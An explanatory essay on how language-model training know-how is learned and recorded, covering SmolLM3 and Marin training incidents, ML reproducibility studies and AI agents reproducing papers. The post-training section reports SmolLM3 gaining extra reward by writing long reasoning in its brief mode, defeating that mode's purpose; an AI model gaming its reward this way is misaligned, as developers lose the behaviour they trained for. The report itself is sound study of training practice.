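Hugging Face's guide describes the training of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model small enough to run on phones. The team trained it on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 chips for nearly a month. Before and during the run, the team carried out more than 100 ablations. The ablations and debugging took about 161,000 chip-hours, compared with 276,000 for the main run. The team's rule was to make a change only after a test had shown that it helped.

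Training speed still fell sharply within hours of the full run starting. One cause was a storage system that could not hold the whole dataset. Another was the data loader, the software that feeds text to the chips, which built an index that grew with the planned number of training steps. The ablations had been too short for the index's size to matter.

The team switched to an older data loader, and the loss became noisier. This reminded the engineers of a bug from a few years earlier, in which their software had shuffled the documents but not the passages within a batch. They checked the loader because they remembered that bug, not because they were following a written rule. They found that it read each document's passages in order, so one long, poor-quality code file could fill a whole batch. They reshuffled the data and relaunched.

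Training then ran smoothly for two days. At about one trillion tokens, the new model was scoring below SmolLM2, an earlier model little more than half its size, at the same point in training, although the loss was still falling and the logs looked normal. The team had already tested nearly every other difference between the two models, so it suspected the way it had split the new model's weights across pairs of chips. Engineers trained a smaller model with and without the split, and the split version did consistently worse. The software had given both chips in each pair the same random seed, so the two halves of the model started with correlated weights.

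The engineers found the fault within a day of noticing the gap and fixed it with a few lines of code. But Hugging Face's earlier ablations at this size had used the same split, so both sides of every comparison had the bug and no comparison could reveal it. The team noticed the gap only because it had saved results from SmolLM2.

Hugging Face abandoned the run after a trillion tokens and started again because it judged that the damaged model would probably be no better than SmolLM2 and cost almost twice as much. It says that teams can correct many other faults without restarting, and that the choice depends on the fault's severity and cause.

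In tests on a 1-billion-weight model, two newer optimizers, Muon and AdEMAMix, reached a lower loss than the standard AdamW. At 3 billion weights they diverged more often, and the team went back to AdamW. The seed bug may have been responsible, but nobody has confirmed it. A learning rate of 0.0003 did slightly better than 0.0002 in short tests, but the team chose the lower rate because it feared instability in a longer run, a risk the tests were too short to measure.

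### Marin 32B: living with loss spikes

Marin publishes its code, data, settings and experiments, including the failed ones. According to the team's post *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025), it trained its 32-billion-weight model in the summer of 2025, and a single researcher kept the run going most days. The team started with the best recipe it had and changed it as evidence came in.

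The team had worked this way on an earlier 8-billion-weight model, without planning its training phases in advance. Late in that work, the loss slowly rose and the usual remedies failed. After tracking many internal quantities, Marin found that the weights in the model's final layer were growing out of control and added a small penalty that stopped the growth. The penalty became a default, and the 32B run used it from the beginning.

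The 32B run behaved as expected for about 70,000 steps, except that it had far more loss spikes than the 8B model. The team posted the loss curve publicly and asked for opinions. Some people said the run was doomed and others hedged, while some people the team trusted said privately that it was probably fine. The loss recovered quickly after each spike, and the model was ahead of the team's earlier models for the same amount of computation, so the team continued training.

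It took precautions, as Marin describes in a later retrospective:

- **At about 56,400 steps**, it lowered its cap on gradient size from the customary 1.0 to 0.2. Gradients were normally about 0.2, and much larger ones often came just before a spike.
- **At about 72,200 steps**, it added a limit on the size of the update itself. The software kept an average over the last 128 steps and cut back any update more than two standard deviations above it.
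- **On a tip from Luca Soldaini**, who worked on the open OLMo models at the Allen Institute for AI, it also began skipping abnormally large updates altogether.

The spikes may have become milder but did not stop. The OLMo code was already public, so the tip contained nothing secret. Soldaini could tell Marin from experience which of the many settings in that code was worth trying.

Then the team accidentally switched off the limit on updates from about step 74,000 to step 80,000. The team thinks this may have contributed to the worse instability that followed. Marin logs every setting, so anyone reading the logs could have seen that the limit was off, but nobody noticed for thousands of steps. Marin's account of the spikes from that June doesn't mention the lapse, which appears only in the later retrospective.

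At about 80,000 steps, the team saw a small spike that they called the "Bad Spike". Afterwards, the loss did not settle back to its earlier level. An alarm set to go off at a certain height would have missed the problem, but people who had seen other runs told the team that a failure to recover was bad news.

The team tried three repairs, and all of them failed. It skipped the step where the spike occurred. It then rebuilt the optimizer's internal records from the last good checkpoint, which it called "necromancy", and this steadied the gradients for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. It also switched to Muon, which looked promising until the loss began to rise. The missing safeguard was probably not the underlying cause, because the spikes returned even after the rebuilt records gave the update limit a proper history.

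### The change of architecture

The team then changed the network's design with training 40 per cent complete. When a language model processes a token, it compares a list of numbers for that token, called a query, with lists for other tokens, called keys, to decide how much attention to give each one. If the queries and keys grow too large, training can become unstable. QK-Norm addresses this by rescaling them before the comparison. A query q becomes γq/RMS(q), where RMS(q) is the root mean square of its entries and γ is a learned scaling factor. Keys are rescaled the same way.

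Marin loaded the weights from step 80,000 into a version of the network with QK-Norm and raised the learning rate gradually over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped, recovered within about 10 billion tokens and had no more spikes. The team had not known that this would work, but reasoned that in the worst case the run would blow up and they would throw the result away.

Researchers at OLMo, Google DeepMind and elsewhere had already reported that QK-Norm protected large models from spikes. Marin's staff considered using it before they began, but decided against it because their 8B model had been stable without it, as had trial runs at 22 and 70 billion weights. Marin attributes the decision to its own "hubris", which seems a little harsh, since the team had tested a model more than twice the size of the one it was about to train, and the result did not hold for the full run.

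A rule requiring QK-Norm would have saved Marin a good deal of trouble, but it would have been wrong for all models. Marin points out that Meta apparently did without the technique on Llama 3 models far bigger than Marin's own, which suggests that a team may not need QK-Norm if it gets its other settings right. Mukherjee's *QK norm* cites a newer 4.5-billion-weight model that also doesn't use it, but concludes that developers can't be sure they don't need it.

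The fix may also make models worse at using long documents. In *Cracks in the Foundation* (August 2026), Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues compared 26 models of about 7 billion weights, trained on the same data but with slightly different designs. They trained each model further on long documents, then tested how well it could use them. Adding QK-Norm to the Llama 3 design, along with a related change in where the network rescales its numbers, lowered the score by 3.8 points. Removing both from the OLMo 3 design raised it by 6 points. Soldaini had also given Marin its tip about skipping updates.

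Three other common design choices lowered the score, and models that combined three or more of the four could lose up to 47 per cent of their performance. Marin 32B combines three. It uses QK-Norm and a memory-saving method that shares keys between queries, and it was trained on passages of only 4,096 tokens. How much performance it lost is uncertain, because the study used smaller models and Marin 32B had not yet gone through long-document training when the team wrote its retrospective. Bertsch and colleagues also found that the loss during ordinary training only weakly predicted the later score. The Marin team judged its fix by that loss, which could not have reliably revealed this drop in performance.

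### A cached test file and a faulty shuffle

After 160,000 steps, the team lowered the learning rate and added higher-quality data for the final phase. The finished model did well on most tests but scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

The cause was contamination, as the model had trained on GSM8K's own test questions and answers from a file in a bundle of maths data. The team had changed its software to leave that file out, but the run used a cached copy of the old version that was still on the cluster. The standard test adds small calculator notes to its worked examples, and these notes confused the model because it had learned the same problems without them.

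The team found the error because the score was strangely low. If the formats had matched, contamination would probably have raised the score, and the team could easily have mistaken this for good training. Only checking the data itself, rather than the results, would have caught that reliably.

Another fault appeared near step 190,000. The loss on the training data shifted and stayed shifted, while the loss on held-out text did not change. This usually happens when a team changes its mix of data, but nobody had. The staff had already begun to suspect their shuffle, which moved the passage at position x in a dataset of N passages to position (ax + b) mod N, where a and N share no common factor. This method uses every passage exactly once and takes very little computation. But if a is very small or very large, passages that were neighbours in the original data can stay close together, so the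 model trains on long runs of similar text.

The team discarded that final phase and restarted it from step 160,000, with a better shuffle and a cleaner set of maths data. The discarded phase used 1.07 trillion tokens, about a sixth as many as the finished model.

| Test | Before repair | After repair | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 tests | 63.0 | 65.2 | 63.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 54.7 | 69.1 | 76.4 |
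| MATH (harder maths) | 10.4 | 15.3 | 12.7 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 29.3 | 42.7 | 23.8 |
| WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 82.4 | 79.5 | 86.8 |

The repaired model beat OLMo 2 32B, until then the best model with fully open data and code, on 14 of the 19 tests. Nobody can say how much each repair contributed, because the team changed the shuffle and the maths data together and added a set of Python code partway through. Hugging Face advises changing one thing at a time for this reason, but another full repeat would have been expensive. The model still scored below OLMo 2 on GSM8K, so contamination probably didn't fully explain its weak maths.

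### Sorting the decisions

| Decision or lapse | Model | What could have settled it, or did |
|---|---|---|
| Remove failed machines and resume | OPT-175B | A rule written beforehand |
| Choose which checkpoint to return to | OPT-175B | A reason found during the run |
| Same random seed on both chips | SmolLM3 | A rule written beforehand |
| Reshuffle passages after a noisy loss | SmolLM3 | Memory of an earlier bug |
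| Carry on despite loss spikes | Marin 32B | Conflicting advice and the team's own judgement |
| Lower the cap on gradients to 0.2 | Marin 32B | A reason found during the run |
| Skip abnormally large updates | Marin 32B | A tip |
| Update limit left off | Marin 32B | A rule written beforehand |
| Add QK-Norm at step 80,000 | Marin 32B | Others' published experience, after other fixes failed |
| Test questions in a cached file | Marin 32B | A rule written beforehand |
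| Replace the shuffle | Marin 32B | A reason found during the run |

Most of the entries that a rule could have settled are mistakes. A standard could require a developer to search the exact files a run will use for known test questions, or to raise an alarm whenever a safeguard's setting changes. Neither takes much skill, and an inspector could check both from records. A duty to keep records would not have been enough, because both Marin lapses happened in a project that logged and published everything. Someone also has to check the records or write software to do it.

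A rule that paired chips need different random seeds is easy to write now that the bug is known, but beforehand it would have been one of thousands of possible checks. Hugging Face already had a broader rule, to test every change before launch, but the team had not thought of splitting the model across chips as a change that needed its own test.

Written rules would have helped much less with the decision to carry on despite the spikes. Marin had expert advice, measurements and earlier runs to draw on, but they conflicted. In its retrospective, Marin thanks six people by name for advice about spikes, and many others who helped privately. Like the British physicists who telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, the team relied on people who had done it before. But a visitor to that laboratory could see the laser working, whereas Marin could not tell whose experience applied to its own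 run.

### How some of this judgement becomes measurement

More recent teams have quantified part of what Marin judged by eye. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on another open model, scores how abnormal the current loss is compared with its recent history and flags a spike when the score exceeds 5. It also counts spikes in branches of the run that the engineers abandoned, which most developers leave out. Most spikes came in the first 40 per cent of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) uses the same threshold for a family of models, the largest with 375 billion weights, and there spikes persisted late into training. A team that had relaxed after the early phase because of the first report would have been unprepared for the later spikes.

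Better monitoring may remove the need for many of these decisions. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a single loss spike in an entire run and attributes this to detailed monitoring that let engineers find and fix recurring problems.

Explanations of loss spikes have also improved. Google researchers found in 2022 that replaying the same data from a different checkpoint does not reproduce a spike, so bad data cannot be the only cause. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) distinguishes the immediate trigger from an underlying instability that makes a model vulnerable to it. It also identifies the cause of slow "time-bomb" spikes, which appear only after long training and can affect even designs that largely prevent sudden spikes. A newer design may therefore look stable for most of a run and still fail near the end.

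### What the public records leave out

Frontier labs do not publish logs like these. SmolLM3 and Marin 32B are small by their standards, and OPT-175B dates from 2021. A frontier lab has more experienced staff and can run more ablations, so it may avoid a faulty shuffle or a repeated seed. It also trains at sizes that nobody outside has experience with, and a mistake costs it far more. Outsiders can't tell whether these advantages or difficulties matter more. Teams also choose whether to publish, and they write most of their accounts after learning how the run turned out.

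The gap is wider for post-training, especially reinforcement learning, which current models depend on heavily. Marin had not yet post-trained its 32B model when it published its retrospective. Hugging Face gives one of the more candid accounts, from a small model called SmolLM3. SmolLM3 can answer either briefly or after long reasoning, and the team used reinforcement learning on maths problems to improve the brief mode. The model earned more reward by producing long reasoning in that mode too, which defeated the mode's purpose.

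The team added a penalty for long answers and tried several limits, settling on 2,500 to 3,000 tokens as the best compromise. It then tried to train both modes together, but each needed its own limit and training became unstable, a problem it had not solved in October 2025. The team had to set the limit by judgement, because the scores did not determine how much extra length to accept for a given gain in accuracy.

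Hugging Face's staff found another post-training fault only through what they call "vibe testing", which means using a half-finished model and noticing when something seems off. The company's data-processing code had deleted every system message (the text in which a developer tells a model how to behave) from the training examples.

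## Why do published machine-learning results often fail to reproduce?

Few developers publish logbooks like Marin's, so most outsiders have to work from a research paper. Reproduction means obtaining the same result again from the published account, with or without the original code. An attempt may fail because the original researchers relied on know-how they could not put into words. It may also fail because they had a lucky run, left out a setting, withheld their code or made a mistake, or because some computations give different answers on different machines. A standard could address most causes other than this know-how by requiring more disclosure or more careful testing, so a regulator needs to know why an attempt failed.

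### Lucky runs

In reinforcement learning, early luck affects the data a program later learns from, so the same method can produce misleadingly different results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot called HalfCheetah ten times with TRPO, a widely used algorithm. They changed only the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. They divided the ten runs into two groups of five and compared the averages. A standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016, which researchers would normally read as strong evidence that the two groups had used different methods.

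One split of ten runs does not show how often this happens, but there was reason to worry. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed, as well as their own, used five seeds or fewer. Some authors reported only their best runs.

Some results fail to reproduce because they depended on the random seed, not because the original team had tacit knowledge that others lack. Anyone with enough computing time can run more seeds and report all of them, and a rule could require this. But repeating a full-scale frontier training run is too expensive, so a developer that finishes one cannot tell how much of the outcome was luck and can repeat only the small experiments that led up to it.

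Henderson and colleagues compared three published implementations of TRPO. With networks of the same size, the programs averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on HalfCheetah. Their programmers had made choices that the algorithm's name and general description left open, and those choices evidently had a large effect on the scores.

### What papers leave out

Edward Raff, a researcher at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, spent years building methods from papers without looking at the authors' code. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) analyses 255 of these attempts, on papers published between 1984 and 2017. Raff generally counted a paper as reproduced if his program confirmed at least three-quarters of its claims. He reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5 per cent. One of them took four and a half years of intermittent work.

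Raff did not record the reasons for failure at the time but later recalled the main ones. Some papers had ambiguous notation or left out a step. Some gave an equation without the derivative needed to implement it, and Raff's own derivation did not produce matching results. Others omitted a setting that seemed minor but made a big difference. Raff rarely suspected that the results were false.

Raff also emailed questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. He reproduced about 68 per cent of the other 205 papers, so the 50 were probably harder than average to reproduce without the authors' help.

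The pattern resembles the spread of the TEA laser, whose builders succeeded only after contact with a laboratory that had a working one. But the laser builders often needed visits, while Raff needed only correspondence. The authors could put whatever they supplied into words, so it could have been written down earlier but had been omitted or withheld. The effect of their replies is uncertain, because authors who answer email may also write clearer papers, and Raff points out that a reply may have encouraged more effort.

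Raff was one person, and many of the papers covered methods for a software library that Raff was writing. Raff never reproduced a paper whose experiments needed a cluster of computers, which is the most relevant finding for frontier AI. Raff suspected that authors left out details of how they had organised the cluster, but lacked the evidence to confirm it.

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tested how much sharing code and data helps others reproduce a study. They chose 30 highly cited studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016 and dropped eight that needed data or hardware they could not get. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22, without contacting the original authors. They reproduced, at least in part, six of the seven studies that came with code and data, and five of the 15 that came with data alone. The sample is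 small, and the team ran out of time on twelve studies.

The quality of the shared code made little difference, and even undocumented or incomplete code was useful if people could read it. Documentation of the data mattered more. In five studies the dataset the team found online did not match the one in the paper, and in four the authors had not explained how they split their data into training and test sets. The team failed to reproduce any of these studies.

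Missing code is not tacit knowledge, because the researchers have it in a file. They have not published it, perhaps to keep an advantage or because tidying it up is a chore. Code can also pass on details that nobody has noticed, as the copied metal frame did for the TEA laser. Running the original program copies all such details at once, which may be why badly documented code worked so well. A rule requiring a lab to keep its code and data exactly as it used them is therefore more useful than a rule requiring it to describe them.

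Ambiguous descriptions are harder to fix. More than half of the 22 papers described their implementation ambiguously, yet the team reproduced some of them anyway, so only some omissions mattered. Gundersen and colleagues suggest that researchers may be unable to tell which details are important. Details omitted for this reason come closest to tacit knowledge.

### Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1

A larger test of this kind began in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper on the method, but not the training data or code. Hugging Face soon started a project called Open-R1 to rebuild the missing parts.

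DeepSeek had also tried its reinforcement learning on an existing open model, Qwen2.5-32B, and reported a score of 47 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to match this score starting from the same model. *DAPO* (2025) reports that a plain version of DeepSeek's published algorithm reached only 30 per cent.

The team had to work out for itself, among other things, how to treat answers that ran past the length limit, how far a single update could push the model towards unusual answers, and what to do with problems that the model always or never solved. Leaving out those problems raised the score from 42 to 50 per cent. The finished method beat DeepSeek's score in about half as many training steps.

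Most of the gap therefore came from a few choices that a skilled team could rediscover in about two months and then write down. The matching score does not show that DeepSeek made the same choices. The experiment also used a model with 32 billion weights, while R1 has 671 billion, so it shows that the method works but not how hard R1 itself would be to rebuild.

### Errors that survive a rerun

Data leakage can make a result wrong even if it reproduces. Leakage happens when a model has access during training to information it should not have, such as the test data. Anyone who reruns the same code gets the same inflated score. Marin's accidental training on test questions was a case of leakage.

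Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, count data leakage as a failure of reproducibility because the evidence does not support the claim. They study sciences that use machine learning as a tool, such as medicine and political science, rather than AI research itself. Their 2023 paper, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, reported 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The running list on their website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields when last updated in May 2024.

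The list includes only papers that somebody has checked, so it does not give a failure rate. Some of the reviews are alarming, such as one in law that found problems in 156 of 171 papers. AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* describes the total as probably "a vast underestimate". *scicode-lint* (2026) cites a more recent review of brain imaging, in which 45 per cent of the MRI studies used procedures consistent with leakage.

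Kapoor and Narayanan examined four papers claiming that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. One paper filled gaps in its data using the training and test sets together, so the training set contained information from the test set. Two others reused a dataset filled in this way, and the fourth relied on variables that stood in for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. They found the errors by checking code and data, and nobody could have found them by reading the papers alone.

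These failures mostly reflect carelessness or inexperience. Many are textbook mistakes, though how to avoid a few kinds of leakage is still an open research problem. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet", on which authors would have to argue, point by point, that no leakage occurred. They acknowledge that authors could make false claims on the sheet, and that nobody can check it without working code and the data.

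### The same computation on different machines

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because 0.1 + 10²⁰ is rounded to 10²⁰, but it calculates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Running a language model involves an enormous number of such sums.

A model can give different answers to the same question even when its operator has set it to choose the most probable token every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to the way a server processes several users' questions together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. This is a better explanation than the one many engineers had given, that the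 parts of a chip finish their work in an unpredictable order.

A forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of one question produced 80 different answers in the company's test. The engineers then rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. This made all 1,000 answers identical, but a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

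Rounding differences can grow as a model generates text. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can swap their ranking, and the model then continues from a different token. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, measured the effect across 12 configurations that differed in batch size and in the number and type of chips. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarises their results. The outputs of models that reason at length diverged on nearly every problem within about the first 100 tokens, and accuracy on AIME 2024 varied by up to 9 per cent, which is more than the margin by which the ByteDance team beat DeepSeek on the same problems.

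This variation is not tacit, because engineers understand its cause and can remove it if they accept slower computation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the fix to a widely used program for running models, and the goal of the 2026 work is identical results even across different types of chip. Until developers adopt such methods, rules that set a pass mark for a safety test and anyone who checks a training run by repeating part of it have to allow for machine variation.

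### What the NeurIPS programme changed

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist for authors in 2019, and other leading conferences followed. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers published at five conferences from 2014 to 2024 for seven items, such as code, public data and a description of the hardware.

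The share of experimental papers with both code and public data rose from 11 to 64 per cent. From this, Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28 to 64 per cent. The estimate is rough because they applied the success rates from 22 studies that Gundersen and colleagues tried to reproduce, rather than rerunning the papers themselves.

Much of this improvement would probably have happened without checklists. Code sharing at NeurIPS grew by about five percentage points a year both before and after 2019. Across all seven items and five conferences, growth sped up after the checklist in 15 of 35 comparisons, which is no more than chance would produce. Hardware was the clear exception. The share of NeurIPS papers describing it rose by 0.8 points a year before the checklist and by 11.7 points a year afterwards.

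The pooled result may slightly understate the change at NeurIPS, where growth also accelerated for four other items: pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English), the division of the data, software versions and the experimental set-up. The method also looks for a change in the rate of growth, so it could miss a single jump. Gundersen and colleagues cite an earlier study that credited the checklists at NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference, with an increase in code sharing.

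One would expect a checklist to affect hardware reporting most, because authors know which chips they used and can name them in a line without giving much away. Publishing code takes more work and may help a competitor, and the conferences whose checklists Gundersen and colleagues reviewed request code but do not require it. A checklist can get authors to disclose facts they already know and don't much mind sharing, but not details whose importance they have missed. A ticked box may also be untrue. Even Coakley and colleagues counted a paper as sharing code if it mentioned a link, without testing whether the link worked.

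Conferences also have no power over companies that do not submit papers. The share of papers with an author from industry has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Papers with industry authors are now documented at least as well as academic ones, but Coakley and colleagues suspect that the remaining ones are essentially academic research. Gundersen and colleagues worry about experiments on large companies' language models, because outsiders have neither the code nor the training data.

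More recently, conferences have begun to reward researchers who check published results. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) argued that flawed papers sometimes win prestigious recognition and that conferences should give researchers a place to refute them. In 2026 NeurIPS made a long-running reproducibility challenge one of its official tracks (NeurIPS, *MLRC 2026*). The track accepts papers that confirm or fail to confirm earlier results, and its topics include AI tools for replicating research.

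### AI agents as reproducers

AI agents now attempt far more reproductions than people could. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could replicate 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference without the authors' code. The researchers, with help from the papers' authors, divided the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best agent, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 per cent, and the models did not beat a group of machine-learning PhDs on a subset of the papers. Some later work uses a simpler version of the test, which grades the code without running it, according to *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), so its scores are not comparable with those from the full test.

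AI agents have nearly mastered reproducing published results when the original code is available and works. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *RECLAIM* that recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, an older test that asks agents to rerun published code. Their own, harder test gives agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with whatever materials were released, and asks them to match one chosen number from each paper within a set tolerance.

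| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| No code | 33 | 5 (15%) |

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the strongest agents of the time may do better. They ran each agent only once per paper. More computing power would not have helped much, since failed attempts used an average of 29 per cent of their allowance. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's figures.

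In another 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but still did not match the published result. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions for comparison, so they cannot tell whether the gap came from an agent error or from differences in seed and hardware.

Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested ten configurations of frontier agents on 93 tasks from 12 research areas in *PAPERBENCHX*. The best configuration earned 59.08 per cent in partial credit but fully completed only 13.98 per cent of the tasks. Agents often built a plausible model and ran the simulations, but were weakest at validating their results.

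In summer 2026 Hugging Face ran a 19-day challenge in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 ICML papers. According to a summary of Abid's post *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, an automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51 per cent of the papers, reproduced 266 papers in full, and found a false or disputed claim in 23 per cent. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and reviewers overturned some of the claimed refutations. Many cases remained unresolved because the authors had not released their materials or the participants could afford only small-scale tests.

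An AI agent reproducing a result from a paper can't ask a colleague or visit a laboratory. If it succeeds without the original code, the paper and general public knowledge must have contained enough to get the result. If scores on such tasks keep rising, more of what looked like tacit knowledge will turn out to have been recoverable, and details omitted from papers will matter less.

The knowledge may still be tacit. A model trained on a great deal of other people's code may have absorbed the habits of good programmers without anyone stating them, much as image software learned to classify rashes. Anyone who can use the model could then draw on that know-how. Agents may also have seen the code of the tested papers during training, which would inflate their scores. Their failures are also a poor measure of tacit knowledge, because many come from giving up early or from missing materials.

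The tests are also far smaller than a frontier training run. Salunkhe and colleagues limited each paper to 96 hours on one high-end chip, or the equivalent, while Hugging Face's main run for the small SmolLM3 model took 276,000 chip-hours. Their agents also know which result they are trying to match, so they can notice that something is wrong and try again, whereas a team training a new model has no published result to check its work against.

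## How does training know-how spread, and how much of it has become a written recipe?

A team training a new model can still check its work against its own forecast, and the Marin project has spent the past year learning to do this. Its 32-billion-parameter model of 2025 had repeated loss spikes and needed emergency repairs. A year later, David Hall, who started Marin with Percy Liang, wrote in the *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) that training a far larger model was going "almost boringly well". He described the year's goal as turning work that had relied on "improvisation and heroics" into "science and infrastructure".

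If Marin has managed this, much of what looked like tacit knowledge in 2025 had just not been written down. Know-how also spreads when engineers change employers, and a developer can acquire some of a rival's results by training on the rival's outputs. AI agents, which now write most of the leading labs' code, may be making the know-how easier to record, or it may be ending up in the agents instead.

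### Forecasting a run before paying for it

Marin's forecasts rely on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's loss to the size of the model, the amount of data and the amount of computation. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes them as a framework for dividing a limited computing budget between a bigger model and more data. A common form is:

L = A·C^(−α) + E

L is the loss and C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in the training run. E is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used, and A and α are constants. Researchers train many small models, fit A, α and E to the results, and use the fitted values to predict the loss of a much larger model.

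The calculation can easily go wrong. Suppose the largest of the small models has a loss of 2.5, and two curves fit the data about equally well. One has a floor E of 1.5 and an α of 0.1, and the other a floor of 1.7 and an α of 0.125. At that point the curves have the same height and slope, but at 300 times the computation the first predicts a loss of 2.07 and the second 2.09, a difference of about 1.3 per cent. The forecast also assumes that the large model's settings suit it as well as the small models' settings suited them. If the learning rate is wrong, the large model will do worse than the curve predicts.

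Delphi, which Marin published in May 2026, supplies those settings by rule. The page for one of its smaller models, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, describes three parts: a recipe that turns a computing budget into a full set of model settings, a collection of models that Marin trained with the recipe on budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs, and a scaling law that predicts the larger models from the smaller ones.

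The recipe replaces some decisions that teams used to make by feel. For example, it multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. This factor is about 0.19 for the largest Delphi model, which trained on about 628 billion tokens. Hugging Face's engineers made a similar adjustment by judgement when they gave SmolLM3 a lower learning rate than their short tests favoured. Delphi's optimizer keeps each main block of weights at its initial overall size, so those weights cannot grow out of control as the final layer of Marin's 8-billion-weight model did.

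Marin registered its forecast for the largest model before training it, so it could not adjust the curve to fit the result. The model has 25 billion weights, and its final loss came within 0.2 per cent of the forecast. Marin made the forecast using 1/300 of the computation used for the run. It trained models at its three largest compute budgets with several random seeds, which makes it less likely that the match was luck.

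Marin also forecasts test scores, which are harder to predict. Below about 10²¹ FLOPs, the models do little better than chance on the tests, even while the probability they assign to correct answers rises smoothly. So Marin predicts that probability and converts it into a test score using a curve fitted to other developers' models. A dangerous ability might behave similarly, with small models scoring near zero while the underlying probabilities improve. Delphi did not test whether anyone can forecast such abilities.

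Marin then moved to mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Marin 535B-A23B has 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active at a time. Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that two smaller mixture-of-experts models finished within 1 per cent of their target loss, with no loss spikes. Larry Dial led the design of the 535B model, which finished pretraining on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens.

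The forecast for that model is a weaker test than Delphi's. Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's engineers, reports in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) that the team made the forecast from runs 300 times smaller. The team regarded it as a lower bound because they planned to keep improving the model during training. If a model beats such a forecast, nobody can tell whether the improvements helped or the scaling law was slightly off.

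Bertsch and colleagues found that ordinary training loss only weakly predicts how well a model will later use long documents. A team could therefore predict the loss to within a fraction of a per cent and still choose a design that makes the model worse at a task the team cares about.

### Choosing the data with a thousand small runs

Marin has also turned the choice of training data into a calculation. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a pipeline that began with 152 open datasets containing 25 trillion tokens. The software removed 2.33 billion duplicate documents and sorted the rest into 200 groups by topic and quality. The team then trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of these groups. They ran a regression on the results to estimate how each mixture would affect test scores, and used it to set the final mixture.

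The pipeline also removes any document that shares 13 consecutive words with a test question or answer. This check would probably have caught the test questions in Marin 32B's cached file if the team had applied it there. It would miss reworded questions.

The regression still requires judgement, because someone has to decide which tests the mixture should improve. The team also has to trust that a mixture which helps small models will help one with 535 billion weights. Microsoft warns in a technical report that the apparent benefits of new datasets often shrink as the computing budget grows.

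Anyone can now download Marin's list of sources, its code and the results of the small runs. Another team could use them to choose its own mixture without hiring anyone from Marin.

### What the recipe left to Dial

Dial's account of the 535B model shows which decisions the recipe left to the team. Marin received 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on 15 July 2026 and wanted the best model it could finish by December. Each week the team asked whether spending another week speeding up the software would produce a better model than starting the training run immediately. The answer depended on how much faster the software would become, which no scaling law could predict.

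Dial also wanted to avoid risk. Marin's goal was to get close to the frontier and prove that it could train large models predictably, so a slightly worse model was far better than a failed run. A developer that wants to be users' first choice may reasonably gamble, because it gains little from a model that falls short of the best. A design that departed substantially from Marin's two earlier models would give up the evidence that those designs were stable, so it had to offer a bigger advantage. Dial wrote this principle down but gave no figure for how big the advantage had to be.

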